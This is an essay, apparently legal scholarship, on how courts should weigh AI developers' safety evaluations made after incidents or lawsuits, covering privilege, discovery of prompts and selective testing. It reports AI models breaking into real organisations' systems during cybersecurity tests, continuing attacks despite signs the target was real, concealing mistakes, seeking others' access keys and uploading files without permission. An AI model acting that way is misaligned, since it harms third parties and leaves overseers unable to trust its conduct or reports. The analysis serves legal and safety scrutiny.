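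Rerunning a routine suite after a lawsuit is harder to classify. The lawsuit prompted the run, but the developer had already set the prompts and scoring, so it had little room to tailor them. It could still choose the model version and settings, run only the favourable parts, or withhold a bad score. It may also have trained later versions to do well on that suite. The rerun should be treated nearly the same as the original tests if the developer runs the whole suite on the version the injured person used and produces the earlier scores for comparison. The suite also needs checking, because it may have changed since the original tests. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its measurement tools evolve and that later results may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A suite that the developer revised after the complaint arrived counts as a new test, even if it kept its name.

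Red teaming directed by defence counsel is the clearest case of research made for litigation. The work begins because of the suit, and counsel chooses what to test and what to disclose. A red teamer normally succeeds by making the model misbehave, and a developer who hires one before launch wants to hear about every failure. But once the developer is a defendant, its lawyers benefit when the red teamer doesn't make the model misbehave, and a tester can produce that result without falsifying anything, by giving up early.

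The 520-prompt evaluation in the earlier example would count as made for litigation if counsel had supplied the prompts or could veto them. If counsel had only signed the contract, and the firm had applied a protocol it already used for other clients, the evaluation would be closer to the rerun of a routine suite. The firm's records should show which happened.

A retained expert who tries to reproduce the disputed conversation is necessarily working for the litigation, since nobody had a reason to study that conversation before. The date the work began is therefore almost worthless as a sign of bias, and the expert's method is a better guide. An expert who tries different settings until the chatbot behaves well, and reports only those settings, has done advocacy research. Writing down in advance how many attempts to make, which stored history to use, and what will count as a match leaves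 little room for advocacy.

A study made for litigation still counts as one after a journal publishes it. *Daubert's Backwash*, a law review article, describes how lawyers and their clients responded to the 1993 decision by funding and publishing studies mainly to support cases they were litigating. A developer could do the same by paying academics to test its chatbot after a suit and submitting the results before trial. That paper would be made for litigation, possibly in the stronger sense. The paper would be independent if a university team had started the project before the suit with its own grant and happened to submit it during the case.

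Peer review may still help the developer's paper by Kozinski's second route, as further proof that the method is sound. But Boden and Ozonoff note that reviewers often disagree, that poorly designed studies can get favourable reviews, and that review rarely catches any but the most blatant misconduct. Reviewers of a red-teaming paper would see the reported prompts but could not see any that a sponsor had dropped.

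### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports were for

Actual post-incident reports are harder to classify than these six types. OpenAI published its figures on sensitive conversations on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, so the lawsuit may have prompted them, but there is evidence that the work started earlier. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had promised better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, a few weeks before the suit. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit, it described the work as already under way and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. A court could check the promise against the original system card, but it would need OpenAI's internal records to see how far the work had got by August.

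The tests had an obvious engineering use. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, used them to train the model, and tracked its performance before and after release. It also expanded its standard tests for future models to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

One of the results was awkward for OpenAI's defence. Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In a sample of 630, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5, which means GPT-4o gave about twice as many. A defence lawyer would hardly have commissioned that comparison. OpenAI's headline figure, a fall of 65% to 80% in replies that missed its standard, did help its reputation, and the lawsuit may have hastened publication. On balance, the figures look more like product work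 that the company also used for public relations than research made for litigation in the stronger sense.

Anthropic's 2026 review was closer to pure engineering. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the access open.

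The organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so they cannot have prompted the review by complaining. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began and published within a week of finding the incidents. However, it conducted the review with Irregular, and both companies were involved in the incidents. Anthropic initially judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own conduct.

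Anthropic later withdrew part of that conclusion. Its researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, did not meaningfully change its behavior when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now found recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements. It had also missed a fourth incident, which it discovered while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

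No lawsuit had shaped the July review, yet its first conclusion was the more comfortable one for the company, and it was partly wrong. Anthropic plausibly attributes this to its wish to disclose quickly. The episode also supports one of Kozinski's reasons for preferring work that predates a dispute. If someone sued over the incidents, a defence expert who blamed only the misconfiguration would have to account for Anthropic's own later findings.

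On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a procedure for reporting more. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) list models that concealed mistakes, searched public code for other people's access keys, and uploaded files to public websites without permission. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI states that such disclosures aim to inform researchers, other developers, policymakers and the public. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, also hoped the disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations".

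OpenAI has an interest in the reports, because a company that publishes voluntarily may influence the rules it later has to follow. The disclosure came a week after Senator Blumenthal's letter. But the reports mostly describe OpenAI's own failures, and nothing in them resembles a defence to a particular claim. They were probably not made for litigation in either sense.

They are less useful for measuring how often such incidents happen, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Any employee can propose a case, and safety and alignment teams review it. Staff who disagree with a refusal to publish can appeal to senior leadership, and legal obligations can delay the release of details. A developer that argued in court that its models had misbehaved only six times would be relying on its own selection of incidents.

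### The overall harm rate and the single conversation

The reference manual's distinction between general and specific causation helps to decide when a late start should count against an evaluation. For a chatbot, the general question is whether a given version can produce a certain kind of harmful reply, and how often. A developer that first measures this after a lawsuit needs a better explanation for the delay than the Bendectin families' experts did, because it already had the model, the staff and a commercial reason to test.

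A developer may still have a good reason for first running a test after an incident, since an incident sometimes reveals that the test was missing. Anthropic admitted that before its incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. The developer should be able to show that it went on to use the new test for its products, as Anthropic did when it added such an exercise to its pre-release checks.

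An AI service often keeps a log of each conversation, which can show every word the chatbot wrote. No instrument made a similar record of what the drug Bendectin did inside a mother's body. If the log is complete, experts don't need to estimate whether the harmful reply occurred, but they may still disagree about why the model gave it and whether another design would have prevented it. Tests of the model can't show whether the reply led to the injury, which is mainly a question for doctors and psychologists.

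A high score on a general test doesn't establish what happened in a particular case either. Haack discusses *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case about a woman injured by a bus on Main Street. Her evidence against the company was that only it had a franchise to run a bus line there. The court found this insufficient because private or chartered buses could also use the street. Haack agrees, because the statistics left out too much of what one would want to know. By the same reasoning, a developer can't show that a particular conversation was safe by proving that its chatbot handles 91% of difficult conversations properly.

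Attempts to reproduce a conversation can also miss a harmful reply, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time at a certain point in a conversation. An expert who reruns that point 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harmful reply (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

Anthropic had the same problem with a reassuring result. One of its research models stopped an attack when it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking. Reruns therefore measure how a model tends to behave, which is the general question, and cannot show that the log is wrong. A defence expert who fails to reproduce a harmful reply has some evidence that it was rare, provided the version, stored history and settings were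 the same.

### Could AI incident analysis claim the forensic exemption?

Kozinski's exception for fingerprint analysis and similar fields would be valuable to a developer. The argument for extending it to AI incident analysis is that some methods are hardly used outside litigation. Boden and Ozonoff's main example is accident reconstruction. They also cite statistical studies of an employer's hiring and pay, which almost nobody does until someone alleges discrimination. Rebuilding one user's conversation to find out why a chatbot replied as it did looks similar.

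But AI incident analysis is already done outside the courts, as when Anthropic reruns its own transcripts, so the reason for the exemption mostly doesn't apply. It would apply more strongly to a narrower speciality that developed around the lawsuits, such as recovering a deleted chat history and proving that no one had altered it.

The exemption also covers less than a developer might hope, because Kozinski was writing about how an expert acquired the expertise. A fingerprint examiner trained for court work can still compare two prints carelessly, or know which answer the police want. Haack thinks the exemption was a mistake because forensic scientists face the same pressure towards a predetermined conclusion as anyone else. Even if a court accepted AI incident analysis as a forensic field, it would still have to ask who controlled the design of the particular test.

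### The railroad's accident report

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem half a century before *Daubert*, under a different rule. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose after a train struck a car at a Massachusetts crossing, injuring Howard Hoffman and killing his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad tried to introduce the statement as evidence.

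The obstacle was the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof of what they assert. A federal statute made an exception for records that a business kept in its regular course. The railroad argued that its accident statements qualified because it took them regularly. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, replied that a company could then get its own version of any accident into evidence by making a habit of recording it. He wrote that the reports' "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading," and contrasted them with payrolls and bills of lading, which a railroad needs in order to run.

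The test in *Palmer* applies well to AI evaluations. A developer that uses a test suite to decide whether a model is ready for release needs those tests for its business. If the legal department orders a standard set of tests after each serious complaint, the tests may be just as regular, but their main use is in court. *Palmer* would not make them inadmissible under Rule 702, which is a separate requirement, and an expert could still testify about them in person. But it does show that a developer can't make a defence evaluation independent of litigation by running it routinely.

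Later law has softened *Palmer*. Under Rule 803(6), the current business-records exception, a court may admit a regularly kept record unless the other side shows that its source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court accepted a railroad's accident report. The employees who wrote it had not been involved in the accident and were unlikely targets of a lawsuit, and federal regulators required the railroad to report accidents.

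AI developers would often find it harder to meet those conditions. The people who investigate a model may work beside the people who trained it, and the law may not require a report. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the kind of events OpenAI was disclosing. OpenAI's new procedure makes the reports regular by setting deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. But Douglas found regularity insufficient, so OpenAI would do better to show that its engineers rely on the reports.

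The hearsay rule restricts a developer that offers its own report, but the opposing side can generally use the company's statements against it. A family suing OpenAI could quote the clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o without satisfying the business-records exception. OpenAI would need that exception, another exception or a live witness to rely on the same page.

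## Legal privilege and the claim that an evaluation was independent

A family can quote a developer's report only if they can get a copy. OpenAI published its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but a developer's lawyers will often want to keep a post-incident evaluation secret, at least until they know the result. US law frequently allows this if litigation was the reason for the evaluation. A developer that has used that reason to keep an evaluation secret will struggle to argue later that it was independent of the lawsuit.

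### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in a stage called discovery. Two protections let a party refuse.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice, the definition Stein (2026) applied to OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. It doesn't cover the facts they discussed. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer for advice about a bad result in a pre-release test, the email may be privileged, but the test result isn't.

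Work product is material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, protects it whether it comes from the party, its lawyer or its consultant. A testing firm's report can therefore qualify even though the firm gives no legal advice. The other side can still obtain the document if it shows a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. A family suing the developer might show this if the company had withdrawn the version of the chatbot that their relative used, because nobody outside the company could then test it.

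A judge who orders disclosure on that ground must still protect the lawyers' mental impressions, opinions and legal theories, which courts call opinion work product. They call the rest fact work product. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated the Ninth Circuit's description of opinion work product as "virtually undiscoverable".

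Whether lawyers asked for the work can affect whether it is protected. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. According to the law firm Dechert, he reasoned partly that the defendant had not prepared them at his lawyers' request and that they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. The text of Rule 26 is broader, since it also covers documents that a party prepares for itself. But if engineers start testing on their own initiative after an incident, the developer has little evidence that they did so because of litigation.

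### Reports with both a business and a legal purpose

An incident report usually serves two purposes, because the company wants to prevent a repeat and also expects someone to sue. To decide whether such a report is work product, many courts ask whether the company prepared it "because of" the expected litigation. Federal judges in Virginia split that into two questions:

- Was litigation a real likelihood at the time, and not merely a possibility?
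- Would the company have produced essentially the same document without it?

The company has to prove that the answer to the first question is yes and the second no. The Ninth Circuit applies a separate test for attorney-client privilege, under which legal advice must be the primary purpose of the communication.

The question about the same document is very close to Kozinski's question about experts, but a developer needs opposite answers to them. In the example of the firm that ran 520 prompts, the conflict would develop like this:

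1. The developer's lawyers hire the firm after the family sues. The family asks for the results.
2. The lawyers refuse. Rule 26 requires them to claim the protection expressly and to describe what they are withholding. If the family challenges the claim, they must prove that the firm would not have produced a similar report without the lawsuit.
3. The result is clean, so the lawyers decide to use it at trial and hand the report over.
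4. The family objects that the developer had the testing done for the litigation. The developer can hardly reply that this was ordinary safety work, because its own lawyers have told the court the opposite.

The developer can concede that the evaluation was not independent of the litigation and take Kozinski's second route, proving by other means that the method is sound. Or it can decide at the outset not to claim protection, and accept that the family will see the results whatever they are. It can't credibly keep the report secret as litigation material while the result is in doubt and then present it as routine safety work once the result is good.

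### Capital One and the Mandiant report

Judges have dealt with this problem most often in lawsuits over data breaches. The bank Capital One confirmed a breach in July 2019. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July, and four days later the bank and the firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, which would investigate "as directed by counsel". Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise in September. When customers suing the bank asked for the report, Capital One claimed that it was work product. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it, and Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in June 2020 (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

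Everyone agreed that litigation was likely when Mandiant began its work. Capital One lost because it could not show that the report would have been different without the prospect of litigation.

The contract weakened the bank's case most. Capital One had signed a services agreement with Mandiant in 2015, and a statement of work from January 2019 already covered incident response, including a final report. The agreement signed after the breach listed the same services, and mainly added a reference to the breach and put Debevoise in charge.

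The way Capital One paid Mandiant supported the same conclusion. It first paid from the existing retainer, which it classed as a "business critical" expense, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It relabelled the payments as legal expenses only in December 2019, according to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*.

Besides the lawyers, the report went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Trenga treated the list of recipients as evidence that the bank had needed the report for its business. He did not hold that sharing the report had forfeited its protection.

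Capital One argued that Mandiant would have concentrated on repairs if the lawyers had not been involved, but the lawyers wanted to know about causes that might create liability. Trenga was not persuaded, because Mandiant's earlier contract already required it to investigate the facts needed for any finding about causes.

His opinion compares several other breaches. At the health insurer Premera, Mandiant was already reviewing the company's systems when it discovered the breach, and the only apparent change afterwards was that it reported to outside lawyers. Courts refused protection there and in *Dominion Dental*, where the descriptions of Mandiant's work before and after the breach were almost identical. Experian won protection because Mandiant's earlier work for it had been separate and the company had not given the full report to its own incident response team. The retailer Target won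 protection after running a separate, unprotected investigation into how its breach had happened, and the judge there read the disputed documents privately before ruling.

The evidence that defeated Capital One's claim is the kind that would help a developer argue that an evaluation was independent. An existing contract, an engineering budget and engineers who use the results all suggest that the work would have gone ahead even without the litigation. But losing a claim of protection doesn't establish independence. Trenga decided that Capital One had not proved its case, without finding that the lawyers had no influence on the report. If a court forces a developer to hand over an evaluation, the developer still has to show who designed it and who could have suppressed it.

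### Consulting and testifying experts

Rule 26 sets different discovery rules for experts who will testify at trial and consulting experts, who only help a party prepare its case. The other side ordinarily can't discover what a consulting expert knows or thinks, unless exceptional circumstances leave it no practical way to get the same information.

An expert hired to testify must sign a report that gives every opinion they will offer, the reasons for each, and the facts or data they considered. The report must also list the expert's publications from the past ten years and court testimony from the past four years, and state how much the expert is being paid for the case.

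The rule protects drafts of a testifying expert's report and most messages between the expert and counsel from disclosure. The exceptions are messages about pay, facts or data that counsel supplied and the expert considered, and assumptions from counsel on which the expert relied. If counsel wrote some of the 520 prompts, the family should be able to find out which ones. The family would probably never see an early draft in which the tester called some of the replies borderline.

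The prompts themselves should be available whoever wrote them. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts' AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes an order that allowed discovery of the prompts an expert had used to analyse documents with an AI tool. The case for allowing discovery of a red teamer's prompts is even clearer, because those prompts are the experiment.

These rules allow a party to run several evaluations and present one. Suppose the developer's counsel hires three firms as consultants, and each runs 520 prompts. Two firms get harmful replies and one gets none. Counsel names the tester from the third firm as a witness and dismisses the other two firms. The family receives that tester's report. It can ask whether anyone else tested the chatbot, but the lawyers can ordinarily refuse to reveal what the other firms found. The tester can truthfully swear that they considered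 no other results, because counsel never shared them.

The clean result is the best of three, so it is weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned test, even though nobody in this story has lied or broken a rule. The family's best chance of seeing the other results would again be if the tested version of the chatbot had been withdrawn, so that the family couldn't test it for itself.

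Plaintiffs can likewise hire several testers and present only the one who got the worst replies. The rules permit this because lawyers on both sides need to explore the weaknesses of a case without revealing what they find to the other side. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't justify the jury in assuming that the evaluation it hears about was the only one.

### Sword and shield

Under the sword-and-shield rule, a party may not rely on the helpful part of its privileged material while using the privilege to hide the rest. If it tries, the judge can find that it has waived some of the protection. Judges in two California copyright cases have applied the rule to tests of AI models. In both cases, the AI company wanted to see its opponents' failed tests.

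In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. Their complaint included prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, and its accurate summaries. OpenAI asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support the claims (Akin Gump, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). A magistrate judge treated the tests as fact work product and ordered disclosure. In August 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) reports her reasoning that the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, so the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about "how to interrogate ChatGPT". Even the negative results were therefore opinion work product.

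Her reasoning is more convincing for prompts than for outputs, since no lawyer decides what ChatGPT replies. It would also apply poorly to a developer's standard test suite if engineers wrote the prompts years before the lawsuit, because those prompts would reveal nothing about how counsel sees the case.

In the other case, music publishers led by Concord allege that Anthropic's Claude reproduces their song lyrics. By May 2025 they had handed over 4,659 records of prompts and outputs, which they said were all they had relied on. Anthropic also asked for their undisclosed tests, arguing that the successes would prove little if they had "required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that the undisclosed tests were work product and refused the request as too broad, but left Anthropic free to make a narrower request once the publishers'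 evidence was clearer.

By December, it was clearer that the publishers planned to call witnesses to testify that they had obtained lyrics from Claude even after Anthropic added safeguards, using prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen held that Anthropic could not cross-examine those witnesses properly without seeing their failed attempts. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output from the witnesses' and investigators' testing after the suit began. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) shows that the order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to the investigators. It did not cover prompts the lawyers had kept to themselves.

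She required only statistics about the tests before the lawsuit, which the publishers mainly wanted to use to show how easily Claude produced lyrics. She wrote that Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator" if the publishers were "supplying the numerator".

The same argument works against a developer. A witness who testifies that 520 prompts produced no harmful reply is also reporting a fraction, and the family needs to know whether the denominator is really 520 or 5,000. By van Keulen's reasoning, the family should get every run the witness and the firm made, including any in which the chatbot gave a harmful reply. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) accordingly warns companies that AI testing can become a "discovery trap".

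The family's access to tests by a separate consulting firm that no witness mentions is less certain. Van Keulen limited the waiver to what fair cross-examination required, and other judges need not follow a single magistrate judge's ruling. Much may depend on how broadly the witness speaks. Describing only these 520 prompts puts those prompts at issue, but telling the jury that "our testing found no harm" invites questions about all of the testing and gives the family a much better argument for seeing the other two firms' results.

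### The OpenAI copyright rulings

A New York copyright case against OpenAI tested how much a company can reveal about its own conduct without exposing its lawyers' advice. An OpenAI employee had downloaded pirated books in 2018, and the company built two training datasets from them. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022, and in 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that the reason was "non-use". When the authors asked for more detail, OpenAI replied that the reasons were privileged, then tried to withdraw the earlier explanation.

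On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)). She found that OpenAI had waived privilege because it had disclosed one of the reasons for the deletion that it claimed were privileged, kept changing its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed copyright wilfully.

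In February 2026 Stein rejected all three and set the order aside. He found that "non-use" was a fact that revealed no legal advice. OpenAI had expressed itself badly and had wrongly told a witness not to answer some questions, but it had consistently claimed privilege over the advice itself. On good faith, he distinguished denying wilful infringement, which the plaintiff has to prove, from affirmatively claiming to have believed the conduct was lawful. A defendant opens privileged advice to inspection only if it relies on that advice to make its case, and OpenAI had promised not to offer evidence of what it believed about the law.

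The ruling is mostly reassuring for a developer that relies on safety testing, because the developer can tell a jury which tests it ran and what they showed without exposing its lawyers' messages about them. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing is a factual claim of this sort. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* likewise concludes that a party may describe what it did and still protect the advice behind the decision.

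A developer may have to disclose a privileged review if it defends itself by citing what it believed. Suppose an executive testifies that the company sincerely believed a model was fit for release. If that belief rested on engineers' results, no legal advice is involved, but if it rested partly on a review by counsel, the family can argue that the developer is relying on the review and must disclose it. That argument is easier to make when the developer routes safety decisions through its legal department.

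Stein's ruling concerned confidential legal advice and does not protect test data that the developer presents. Van Keulen's order is more relevant to a defence evaluation because it concerned tests that a party meant to use as evidence. Neither ruling binds the judges in San Francisco or Florida.

### Would disclosure stop developers from investigating?

Developers can object that if courts distrust their favourable reports and order them to give plaintiffs the unfavourable ones, their safest course may be not to investigate.

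Capital One made a version of the argument to Trenga, calling the order "unworkable" because companies would stop keeping incident investigators on retainer, or would hire unfamiliar ones after each breach. He answered that companies could still protect genuine legal work by using different vendors, instructions or teams. Target had done roughly that. An AI developer could let its engineers investigate openly while a separate team advises counsel in confidence. This arrangement answers the objection fairly well, although it would also tempt the developer to send the worrying questions to the confidential team.

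The objection is much weaker against a discount than against disclosure. A discount affects only the reports a developer chooses to offer in its own defence. An engineer who wants to find a fault is no worse off if a judge later gives less weight to a test directed by lawyers. If anything, a discount gives the developer a reason to test sooner and through its ordinary safety staff. Disclosure could deter testing more, because the plaintiff may be able to use an honest report as its best evidence.

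Federal evidence law already has a compromise for a similar problem. Under *Rule 407*, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The drafting committee reasoned that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because people can learn from an accident that was nobody's fault. Its more important reason was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

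Retraining a chatbot after a suicide would normally count as a subsequent remedial measure. Courts disagree about whether the investigation that led to the retraining also counts. Massachusetts excludes the results of a defendant's inquiry into the causes of an accident, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026). The argument for excluding them is that companies will not repair a fault if they are afraid to look for it.

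Most courts read the rule more narrowly. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence treatise, states that post-accident reviews generally fall outside it. An investigation doesn't prevent further accidents until someone acts on it. The wider reading also has no obvious limit, since a company afraid of its own report would be just as afraid of the facts in it, and no court could withhold all the facts about an accident from the injured person.

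A report's purpose can also matter. In a 2019 Florida case against the medical device maker Zoll, the court declined to exclude an outside auditor's report written after the injury, because Zoll had hired the auditor to address a communication problem with its regulator, not to fix the alleged defect. Bexis (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, called the decision inexplicable.

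Comparisons between AI models can be hard to classify as either investigation or repair. For example, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A family might offer that figure as analysis of the old product, GPT-4o. OpenAI could respond that it proves only that a later model was better, which is what Rule 407 excludes. A judge could admit GPT-4o's score and leave out GPT-5's, but the percentage alone doesn't show what either score was.

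California's version of the rule gives a manufacturer less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep one improvement out of evidence. Congress and the federal courts took the other view in 1997, when they extended Rule 407 to product defects.

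The reasoning in *Ault* applies well to AI developers. An unrepaired fault in a chatbot with millions of users will recur, and each recurrence may bring another lawsuit. Anthropic began its July 2026 review when nobody was threatening to sue over the incidents it found. We can't infer from one company's conduct how all developers would respond to wider disclosure, but they have a strong incentive to find recurring faults.

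The deterrence argument is weakest where the law requires an investigation anyway. After Billy Olivier, a contractor's employee, tripped on an Exxon oil platform in 2017, Exxon investigated the accident and then tried to keep the investigation out of the trial under Rule 407. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, in *Billy D. Olivier versus Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2022), refused to exclude it, noting that federal regulations had required the investigation and that investigations do not by themselves prevent accidents. The court also cited an appeals court's earlier view that excluding a repair is "particularly inappropriate" when the authorities would have demanded it anyway.

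If the law requires an AI developer to report an incident, the developer can't choose to learn nothing about it. It can still choose how far to investigate beyond what the law requires and how much to write down. Fear of disclosure is more likely to affect those choices than the choice to investigate at all.

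## The argument for a discount, and how large it should be

The rules on consulting experts let a developer's lawyers commission several evaluations and show the jury only one. A juror who suspects they did so still has to decide how much to believe the evaluation shown. Ignoring it would discard real evidence if the testers were thorough, but taking it at face value could reward the developer for withholding the others.

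The case for a discount has four steps:

1. The developer gains from a clean result.
2. The developer or its lawyers control the design of the evaluation, the effort that goes into it and the release of the results.
3. That control makes a clean result more likely even if the system is unsafe.
4. A clean result from such an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be from a tester with nothing to gain.

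### Does each step hold?

Once somebody has sued, the developer's interest in a clean result is hard to dispute. A misleading result is risky, because the family can test the same chatbot and contradict the developer in front of the jury, and a real fault will go on harming users. But these risks are more likely to deter outright fraud than to stop a tester from giving up early.

Developers have more mixed interests before a launch than in litigation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating the most capable AI models, argues that commercial pressure leads developers to design evaluations that confirm a model is ready rather than find the most failures. It concludes that self-evaluation cannot ensure safety. That may be true, but self-evaluation can still be informative. OpenAI published GPT-4o's 73.5% score itself, and Anthropic found intrusions in its own logs that the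 victims had missed. Engineers could use these bad results to make repairs, while defence lawyers can use bad results to decide whether to settle but have no use for them at trial.

The developer has nearly complete control when counsel directs the red teaming, and much less when staff rerun a fixed test suite. How much that control matters depends on how much the testers' choices change the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined four properties of models, including truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It found that scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps, could raise or lower measured sycophancy. No major evaluation standard requires testers to try a model in paired formats, so a developer could choose the more flattering one without breaking any rule. The paper did not test dangerous abilities, where the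 effect could be larger or smaller.

Outsiders also struggle to check how hard testers tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies partly on whether their testers try as hard as real attackers would. One policy scored 75% on this criterion. It listed techniques such as fine-tuning (further training), but gave too little detail about attackers' assumed resources.

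The clearest example of AI developers using their control, rather than just having it, comes from marketing. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of models based on users' votes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a legal benchmark, cites an audit that found providers had tested dozens of private variants there and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the effect with a family of model variants whose average score was 1,200. Testing 20 of them privately raised the expected best score by about 50 points, enough for a weaker family to overtake a stronger one.

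The law professor Jonah Gelbach worked out the equivalent for lawsuits in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014). He imagines a defendant who is liable if some soil is contaminated. If it is, each soil test has a 25% chance of missing the contamination. The chance that at least one test misses it is 58% with three tests and 94% with ten, and the defendant needs only one clean result to show the jury.

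A plaintiff can also test clean soil repeatedly, hoping for a false alarm, and disclose only that result. But if the test raises false alarms only 5% of the time, fifteen tests give the plaintiff a 54% chance of getting one. Many tests miss real problems more often than they report imaginary ones, so a defendant tends to need fewer hidden repeats than a plaintiff to get a favourable result.

Robertson replies in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that lawyers rarely need to try several experts, because experts have track records. A competent lawyer picks a favourable one at the first attempt and avoids paying several people to learn the case. He cites a study of physicians who often testified about neurological birth injuries, in which only 21% came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

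His point about cost is weaker for AI, because rerunning an automated test is cheap. His point about choice probably still applies, since a lawyer can learn from a testing firm's earlier reports how hard it looks for failures. Rerunning tests and choosing a lenient firm can both produce a clean result for an unsafe system. Only measurement can establish how often paid testers actually behave this way.

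Control over an evaluation weakens a clean result as evidence of safety only when it raises an unsafe system's chance of getting one by a larger proportion than a safe system's. If a lenient scoring rule doubled the chance for both, a clean result would be exactly as informative as before. Control usually does help unsafe systems more, because a safe system passes most fair tests anyway, so its chance of a clean result has little room to rise.

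### Is it a fallacy to judge a test by its origin?

A developer can object that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion based solely on origin. If the report contains every prompt, setting and reply, the jury can examine those and ignore who paid for the evaluation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, gives the best form of the objection in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. The pavement is then more likely to be slippery at night. But someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Similarly, an expert's reputation suggests that good arguments exist, but it adds little once the listener has the arguments in full. On this view, a tester's bad reputation should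 also matter little once the tester's arguments are available in full.

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions, that the listener understands the technical argument and has all of it. He accepts that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority, because a better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. Jurors often don't understand the technical argument, which is why the developer needs an expert witness, and they don't have all of it if some tests are undisclosed.

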